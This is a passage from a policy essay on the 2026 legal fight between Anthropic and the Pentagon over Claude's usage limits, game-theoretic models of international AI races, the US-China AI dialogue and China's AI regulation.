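The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, an unelected executive has a say in how the country fights. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander may not have time for such a call during an operation.

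The second part of the case concerns reliability. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and nobody can fully predict when a model will refuse. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly train its views into a later model, whatever the contract allowed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology makes operations uncertain by keeping control over lawful military uses.

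Anthropic replied that it knew its model's weaknesses better than its customers did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the word "lawful" offered too little protection, because existing law predates the large-scale monitoring that AI makes possible. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

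Anthropic denied that its limits gave it a veto over operations. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

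Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. This weakened the government's case, as did its concession in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its concern about training is more serious, because tests before deployment can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But that could happen with any company's model, including one sold for all lawful uses. The government's argument about accountability doesn't depend on these technical details and is harder for Anthropic to answer, though it is a better reason to buy from another company than to punish Anthropic.

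The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic prohibits. In November Michael told CNBC that the company did not allow weapons development or battlefield management. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws had to be filed separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one.

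| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
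| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Harmed Anthropic | Made no difference |
| Outcome | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, relied on the word "manipulate". In his view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but considered its motive legally irrelevant. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. It also accepted that the Pentagon needed a clean break, because checking each system that used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

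Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious functions, so she argued that the word should cover only similar acts of subversion or deception. Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, she wrote, and Anthropic was an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being formally designated a national security threat.

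National Law Review gives examples of how far the majority's reading could reach. A software company that can cut off customers who do not pay might count as a supply chain risk, because it could deny the government access. Any company that can send out updates might also count. The government may never use the law this way, but a supplier that wants to keep a safety limit has to consider that it could.

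The wording of the laws explains why the courts defined a supply chain risk differently, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's public advocacy for years and kept negotiating. In her ruling a month earlier, Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon had also accepted the two limits for two years, and that officials first raised a supply chain risk only after the argument became public. Michael began his memo with the contract terms, then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as something that increased the risk, so it is hard to conclude from the memo that criticism played no part.

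Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

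### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had alternatives. At the February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

The January order required OpenAI and every other new supplier to accept any lawful use. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. A technical safeguard can work well if the company controls it and the customer cannot switch it off. But a promise in a contract gives the company something to enforce even when the technology fails, and Anthropic wanted to keep such a promise for the two uses. Under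 an all-lawful-uses clause, the limits change whenever the law does, and government lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows.

Competition between suppliers helped the government avoid one supplier's safety conditions here, though it can also help a government that wants a safer product. If one developer insists on a limit and another does not, the government can buy from the second, and the first loses money without preventing the use it objected to. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google still filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic.

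A country can therefore prize its AI industry and still punish one of the industry's leading firms. The Trump administration wanted American developers to win the race with China and wanted Mythos for its own agencies, but it did not want a supplier that refused its terms and argued with it in public. The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, which went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures in March, so Anthropic's survival is little evidence of what they would have done to a company without a court's protection, or to a smaller one.

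### Proposals for public control

One response to such disputes is to give the government more control over developers. The mildest form is a contract condition, such as the incident reporting in the Senate bill. These conditions affect only companies that want government business, and the department that writes them may care more about performance than public safety.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act as he threatened, the government would have kept Claude without having to persuade Anthropic. Lawfare recounts that he dropped the idea in favour of the designation, so no court decided whether the Act could force a developer to abandon a safety limit. Compelling a developer would prevent the government from losing access in a crisis, but it would not make the model more reliable, and it would remove a limit without putting any public check in its place. Engineers who object to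 the work could also resign.

The most drastic proposal is public ownership, in which the government buys a frontier developer or builds its own. A public laboratory would have no shareholders pushing it to release models early, and officials could see its test results without asking a company for them. The government could still leave the daily work to a private operator, as it does at its nuclear weapons laboratories. But Anthropic alone would cost about $2 trillion at its November share price, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A president would probably also need authority from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without it.

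Ownership would also put the user, the developer and the overseer inside one government. If the Pentagon wanted a model for mass surveillance, no outside company could refuse to supply it, and secrecy might keep the public from finding out. That would suit people who think only elected officials should decide such questions, but it would worry anyone who thinks the law has fallen behind the technology, unless Congress gave an independent body the power to inspect the laboratory and stop its work. If the government bought only part of a company, it would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the value of its shares.

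Congress could instead settle the two disputed uses, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, by law. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought and would leave the decision with elected officials, as the government says it wants. Until then, any limit beyond existing law has to come from Pentagon policy or a supplier's contract, and since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to keep such limits out of its contracts.

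## How rivalry between countries weakens safety rules

Two governments that relax safety rules for rival AI developers can both end up in more danger, just as two that subsidise rival exporters can both end up poorer. But an AI catastrophe could hurt the country that caused it, so a government may have a selfish reason to keep its rules even if its rival drops them. Whether it has one depends on how bad it expects a catastrophe to be, how much it would gain from beating its rival, and how much the rules slow its companies down.

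### A two-country game

The numbers in this game are invented for illustration. Two countries each choose strict or lax safety rules for their AI developers, without knowing the other's choice. The country that wins the race gets a payoff of 10 and the loser gets 0. If both have the same rules, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but if only one is lax, it has an 80 percent chance. A catastrophe subtracts *C* from each country's payoff, whoever caused it. Its probability is 2 percent if both countries are strict, 10 percent if one is lax and 14 percent if both are.

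The table gives the average result for a country, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Own rules strict | 5 − 0.02*C* | 2 − 0.10*C* |
| Own rules lax | 8 − 0.10*C* | 5 − 0.14*C* |

If its rival is strict, a country that goes lax adds 3 to its expected winnings and 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so it gains if 0.08*C* is less than 3, that is, if *C* is below 37.5. If the rival is already lax, going lax still adds 3 but raises the risk by only 4 points, so the country gains if *C* is below 75.

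When *C* is below 37.5, each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose lax rules although both would prefer to be strict together. At a *C* of 20, for example, each gets 2.2 but would get 4.6 if both were strict. Neither can fix this alone, because a country that was strict by itself would get 0.

When *C* is between 37.5 and 75, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. At a *C* of 50, a country with a strict rival gets 4 if it is strict too and 3 if it is lax, while a country with a lax rival gets −3 if it is strict and −2 if it is lax too. A country should therefore be strict if it thinks the chance that its rival is strict exceeds 75/*C* − 1, which is 87.5 percent at a *C* of 40, 50 percent at 50 and 25 percent at 60.

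Above 75, both countries are strict whatever they expect of each other, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.

Since the prize is 10, a catastrophe has to be almost four times as bad as winning is good before a country will stay strict, even if its rival is strict too. Governments also act on what they believe *C* to be, so two governments that doubt the danger will relax their rules even if knowing the true *C* would have made both careful.

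### Published models of the race

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

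Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* · *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *µ* / (*e* · *n*)

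or at full safety if *µ* is at least *e* · *n*. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, an *e* of 1 and a *µ* of 1, it is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams instead have an *e* of 0.5, they choose full safety. A higher *µ* also helps, because capability then decides the race and cutting corners achieves little.

Information makes the race more dangerous. Two teams with an *e* of 1 and a *µ* of 2 choose full safety if they know nothing about either team's capability. If each knows only its own capability, a weak team reduces safety to have a chance of winning, and the calculated probability of disaster is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the probability is 42 percent. The leader then chooses a safety level of only *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability, so a narrow lead means low safety. At any higher level, the second team would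 gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Public rankings of American and Chinese models give governments roughly this kind of information. When enmity and *µ* are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, extended the analysis to a race with many rounds, in which safe development is slower and costs more. In the basic version of their model, the risk falls on the developer that skips safety precautions. That assumption fits a company that might ruin itself better than it fits a disaster that crosses borders.

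*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the model closest to the two-country game. Two countries choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do, how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build such a system. Both countries race when the potential harm is low and pause when it is high. At some levels in between, both would pause if they trusted each other.

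Roussel and colleagues also found a fourth outcome, in which a country that is well ahead pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. The game above cannot produce this outcome because its countries are identical. When the two countries are nearly level, the danger is that both race. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, because a country is less sure that it would gain anything by racing.

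The paper argues that governments are raising their estimate of the danger, which would make a pause more likely. Its evidence is mostly petitions and polls, such as a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Petitions and polls are weak evidence of what officials in Washington or Beijing believe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

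*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour slower development. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, they may still race.

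*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities can make restraint harder in a race of this kind. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found ignorance of capabilities safest. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to each other. If countries can respond, each needs to see what the other is doing before it can reward restraint.

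All these models simplify the world. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the two sides as equals and describes this as consistent with the race between the United States and China. Two players may also be too few. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). Few of those projects could pay for a frontier model today, but an agreement between two governments would not bind projects in other countries.

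### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri disputes the premises that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers a lot, and that speed brings safety. He does not build a model, but these premises would determine the numbers in one.

A lead that wears off quickly is a smaller prize. If winning is worth only 5, a country gains half as much by relaxing its safety rules, and the boundaries in the game fall from 37.5 and 75 to 18.75 and 37.5. A catastrophe half as bad would then be enough to keep both countries strict.

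Abiri's evidence comes mainly from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. The American lead fell from nine percent to two between January 2024 and February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, the lead fell during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $6 million to train a model about as good as one that cost its American competitors roughly $100 million, though DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

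He attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. These are good reasons to expect ideas to spread, but the measurements may exaggerate how far China had caught up. When the best models all score close to full marks on an exam, the gap between their scores has to shrink. Users who vote on everyday answers may also miss differences in harder work, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. The figures also stop more than a year before Anthropic released Mythos, so they cannot show how large the gap was at the end of 2026.

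The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, more recently estimated in a scenario that the follower is four to eight months behind. The estimate is a judgment, not a measurement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the middle of that range, six months, in a model of two countries. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

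The 12 months also come from the scenario, and the model can match both figures only by assuming that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If that is roughly right, the spread of ideas shortens the lead but also gives the leader time to be careful, because a safety rule that slows the leader slows the follower too. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Abiri's claim that a lead is hard to keep is therefore better supported than the implication of his figures that the lead has already gone.

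A short lead may still be very valuable, especially to an intelligence agency. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

### How much safety rules slow a developer

In the game, the lax country's 80 percent chance of beating a strict one reflects how much safety rules slow a developer. If the rules hardly slow a developer and the lax country wins only 60 percent of the time, going lax gains it 1 rather than 3. Mutual strictness then becomes stable at a *C* of 12.5, and above 25 both countries are strict whatever they expect of each other. Rules that hardly slow developers therefore protect against a race in much the same way as a smaller prize.

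Much of Abiri's evidence that rules impose little burden comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, which cut the time to market by 40 percent compared with its normal approval process. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but that comparison proves little, because promising firms are more likely to be selected and to finish. The US Food and Drug Administration reduced its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress funded it with industry fees and modernised its procedures. Even 9.9 months would be longer than the lead Gan assumes.

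Regulation can also impose large costs or long delays. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, increased banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to research Abiri cites, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. In China, a mandatory security assessment reportedly held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, although most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks once officials had standardised the paperwork. A slow review can therefore delay a developer by as long as its whole lead over rivals, but the same rule can cause a much shorter delay when officials know how to apply it.

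The American rules of 2026 seem to cause little delay by this measure. The first draft of Trump's June order called for a 90-day government review, half as long as a six-month lead. The signed version has a voluntary 30-day window, about a sixth of that lead. Even these fractions overstate the effect on research, since a company can keep developing while officials test a finished model. The company mainly loses sales, along with whatever it would have learned from customers.

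A rule that limited research itself would cause a longer delay, though perhaps still a small one. In Gan's model of competing companies, a developer that halves the share of its computing power devoted to making models more capable needs 22.1 months instead of 18 to make the same progress. The delay is small because the developer's computing power still doubles every six months. If chips or electricity became scarce, the delay would be longer.

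Europe's weakness in technology has causes other than regulation. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who puts more weight on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. The evidence supports his narrower claim that the design of a rule matters greatly. It does not show that a strict licensing system for frontier models would have a low economic cost, because no country has tried the kind now proposed in American bills.

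### Whether a lead buys safety

People who want to win first and regulate later also say that this makes the world safer, which is a claim about the catastrophe probabilities in the game. Abiri disputes it because dangerous capabilities spread along with useful ones, so a country that races may give its adversaries the same tools a few months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so developers reach each level knowing less about how to control it than they would at a slower pace.

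The best reply is that only a country in the lead can slow down without falling behind. A cautious country that is ahead can use its lead to test its models and improve its safety methods before going further, but one that is level with a reckless rival cannot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made part of this argument to Congress in 2023, when he said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values, though he has since called for slower development.

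Gan's model partly supports this reply. When both countries race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent if both pause for that long. But in the model, some domestic rules lower the danger from the leader's own AI and still raise the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up at a high level of capability.

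The starting risk of 80 percent and most of the other inputs are illustrative. More importantly, the low figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because it then defends everyone against the other country's AI. Without that assumption, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower still finishes its own dangerous development. A lead therefore improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work and can then contain the danger from its rival. Someone who favours racing has to explain why a government that refused to slow down when its lead was at stake would slow down later.

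Even if the reply is right, the conflict remains. Suppose that when only one country is lax, it uses its lead well enough to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5. For any *C* between about 33 and 100, each country then wants to be lax if the other is strict, and strict if the other is lax. At a *C* of 50, the lax country gets 5.5 and the strict one gets −0.5. Each would like the other to be strict, but if both are lax, both get −2. Washington may be convinced that the world is safer with America ahead, but Beijing has little reason to agree to be the strict one.

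### Real rivalry and its use as an argument

The rivalry between the United States and China is real. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told China's top officials to master advanced chips and the software AI depends on. The US government restricts exports of such chips even though its own companies lose money as a result. Nvidia expected one set of restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. A government that accepts such losses probably believes it is in a race.

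But people also use the race between countries to argue against rules that have little to do with it. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly for the same reason. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". These claims may be sincere, but the companies that make them also stand to benefit.

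The argument that safety rules could make a country fall behind its rivals is strongest against limits on training models at home, because, unlike rules for every model sold in the country, those limits don't reach foreign developers who train elsewhere. Someone who makes this argument only because they fear falling behind should welcome a rule that also bound China, at least if it were possible to check that China complied.

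American companies also race each other. Gan's model of competing companies includes no foreign country, yet its three companies make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 under a common rule. If this is even roughly right, a government could slow its developers considerably without reducing the part of their speed that comes from foreign competition. The White House accord that six companies signed in September would not do this, because it provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

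### The US-China dialogue on AI

In late September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still uses the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, in which the governments promise to exchange views and meet again in or before November. The passages on AI neither limit development nor provide for inspections.

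Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, and to try to prevent misunderstandings.

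Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, and that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. In a speech to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His objection seems to cover rules that would bind China too, so fear of a Chinese advantage cannot fully explain it.

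The most concrete result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that military AI decisions should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced it on 20 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In February the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop a similar limit from its contract. Bessent did not say what counts as a major action or how either country would know that the other was complying.

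BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Other accounts of the summit do not confirm this, and it fits poorly with what Trump said the same day. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

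### Why verification matters

Talks could help most in the middle case of the game, where each country would be strict if it trusted the other. But a promise alone gives little reason for trust. At a *C* of 50, a country that secretly plans to be lax gets 3 if its rival is strict and −2 if its rival is lax, so it has a strong incentive to promise to be strict in the hope that its rival will be too. A country that means to keep its word would make the same promise. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its word, and in the middle case that is almost enough to keep both countries strict, because neither wants to be lax when it knows its rival is strict.

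When *C* is below 37.5, knowing that the rival is strict makes cheating more attractive, so verification has to come with a threat to respond. At a *C* of 20, a country that cheats successfully gets 6, while honest cooperation gives it 4.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time and goes lax as well, the cheater gets only 2.2. Honest cooperation is the better choice if the chance of timely discovery is at least 37 percent, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

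Gan reaches a similar figure in his more detailed model, where a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter the follower at the start of a pause. He warns that this becomes harder to achieve as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power and a country that cheats can catch up faster. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find violations sooner, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The agreement can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but there is no agreement if it costs twice as much.

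The AI Futures Project has proposed that each country declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and train models only at sites the inspectors have checked. These inspections are more intrusive than anything the September dialogue provides. They could also reveal how capable each country's models are. In Armstrong's model, that kind of information would make the race more dangerous if the agreement later failed. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model omits this risk because the only cost of monitoring it includes is the money spent.

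## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have responded

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each loosened some AI rules or put off writing them. But China and the EU have also added rules during the AI race, so rivalry alone does not decide how strict the rules are. The EU now has binding duties for the largest models, which Britain has promised but not introduced.

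### China's crackdown and its reversal

In 2020, the Chinese government began a regulatory campaign against its largest technology companies, despite its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a trade war with the United States that had begun in 2018. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) describes how the campaign began in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. On 2 November, four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. About a week later, the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for online platforms. Data security and education regulators joined in, and the campaign spread to e-commerce, ride-hailing and private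 tutoring.

American and European regulators moved much more slowly against similar companies because they had to wait for legislation and answer to courts. But the speed of the Chinese campaign frightened investors, and the companies it targeted lost more than $1 trillion in market value. By 2023 the economy was weak and youth unemployment was above 20 percent, and officials began to loosen their controls. That September, after businesses complained, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed ending security assessments for most data transfers abroad.

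The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy into four periods: light regulation from 2017, a crackdown from 2020, a loosening from 2022 to revive growth, and an unsettled period since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. China was competing with the United States in all four, so rivalry cannot explain why policy tightened and then loosened so sharply. The state of the economy explains the loosening better, though American limits on chip exports probably strengthened the case for it.

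### The generative AI measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version came out in July and was much less strict.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal business use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
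| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Model that produces illegal content | Provider must fine-tune it within three months | No deadline |
| Misbehaving users | Provider must suspend or end service, even for unethical conduct | Provider may warn them or limit functions, for illegal conduct only |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

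The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final text. They included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the main economic planning agency, all of which promote AI. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted growth prevailed over those who wanted control. Another Chinese legal scholar, Zhang Linghan, defended the result by arguing that failing to develop AI was the biggest threat to national security.

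Some of the softening would probably have happened without a race. The first draft of China's e-commerce law, released in 2017, had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them. Chinese drafts can evidently lose their strictest parts through ordinary bargaining, even when nobody thinks national security is at stake.

The final measures kept the parts that protect the Communist Party's control of public debate. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" in their services, and a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before launch. In early 2024 Zhang described the assessment as the only licensing requirement of its kind in the world. Officials applied it leniently at first, approving 11 companies about two weeks after the measures took effect and more than 40 models and applications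 by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that by then many companies only had to register their assessment with a local CAC office.

### Why Chinese regulators go easy on AI companies

Zhang argues that the Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, especially facial recognition, so strict rules would hurt its own investments and suppliers. American export controls give it another reason to help these companies catch up, and a weak economy makes it reluctant to impose costs on any growing industry. Harms such as job losses and discrimination have not yet threatened political or social stability. Zhang therefore expects strict rules on content and lenient ones on almost everything else.

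The leniency spreads because Chinese officials and judges answer to their superiors and watch for changes in what the leadership wants. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could be protected by copyright. The presiding judge said in an interview that the ruling would encourage people to use AI for creative work. The government had made clear in its generative AI measures that it wanted the industry to grow, though the measures did not instruct courts to decide such cases this way.

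Zhang expects Chinese leaders to act decisively once a danger is obvious, but worries that this will be too late. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, includes a similar description of a government that often waits to act until a problem is highly visible and politically important. Driverless cars are an exception because existing law was not written for them, and companies cannot operate them until the government changes it.

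Other evidence fits her account less well. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, although officials still connected it with technological competition. Officials also reportedly held back Baidu's chatbot for a security assessment, which a government that cared only about the race would be unlikely to do.

### The general AI law

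China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Zhang Linghan, quoted in Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, observed that the new plan mentioned only advancing legislation for the sound development of AI.

The legislature chose a smaller step that October, adding an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) lists support for basic research among the article's priorities. A spokesman for the legislature said the revision would address the challenges AI creates online and promote the technology's orderly development (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*).

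China put a broader AI law back on its agenda in 2026. In March the head of the legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported. The State Council's plan of 11 May went further and mentioned comprehensive legislation, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the government wants to speed up this work and improve the law on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. That could mean one general law or several narrower ones.

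The government dropped the draft law a few months after DeepSeek's success, perhaps to avoid burdening an industry that had just caught up. But it took up the idea again a year later, even though the rivalry was no weaker. Slow procedure explains the lack of a law even less convincingly, because the CAC and its partner agencies finished the generative AI measures in three months.

### Rules on companion chatbots

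The rules on human-like AI services are the best test of Zhang's account, because they came two years after she published it. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, sets out the main duties. Providers may not pander excessively to users, encourage them to become emotionally dependent, or offer minors a virtual partner. They must send users a reminder after two hours online without a break, and they need a security assessment before launching a service.

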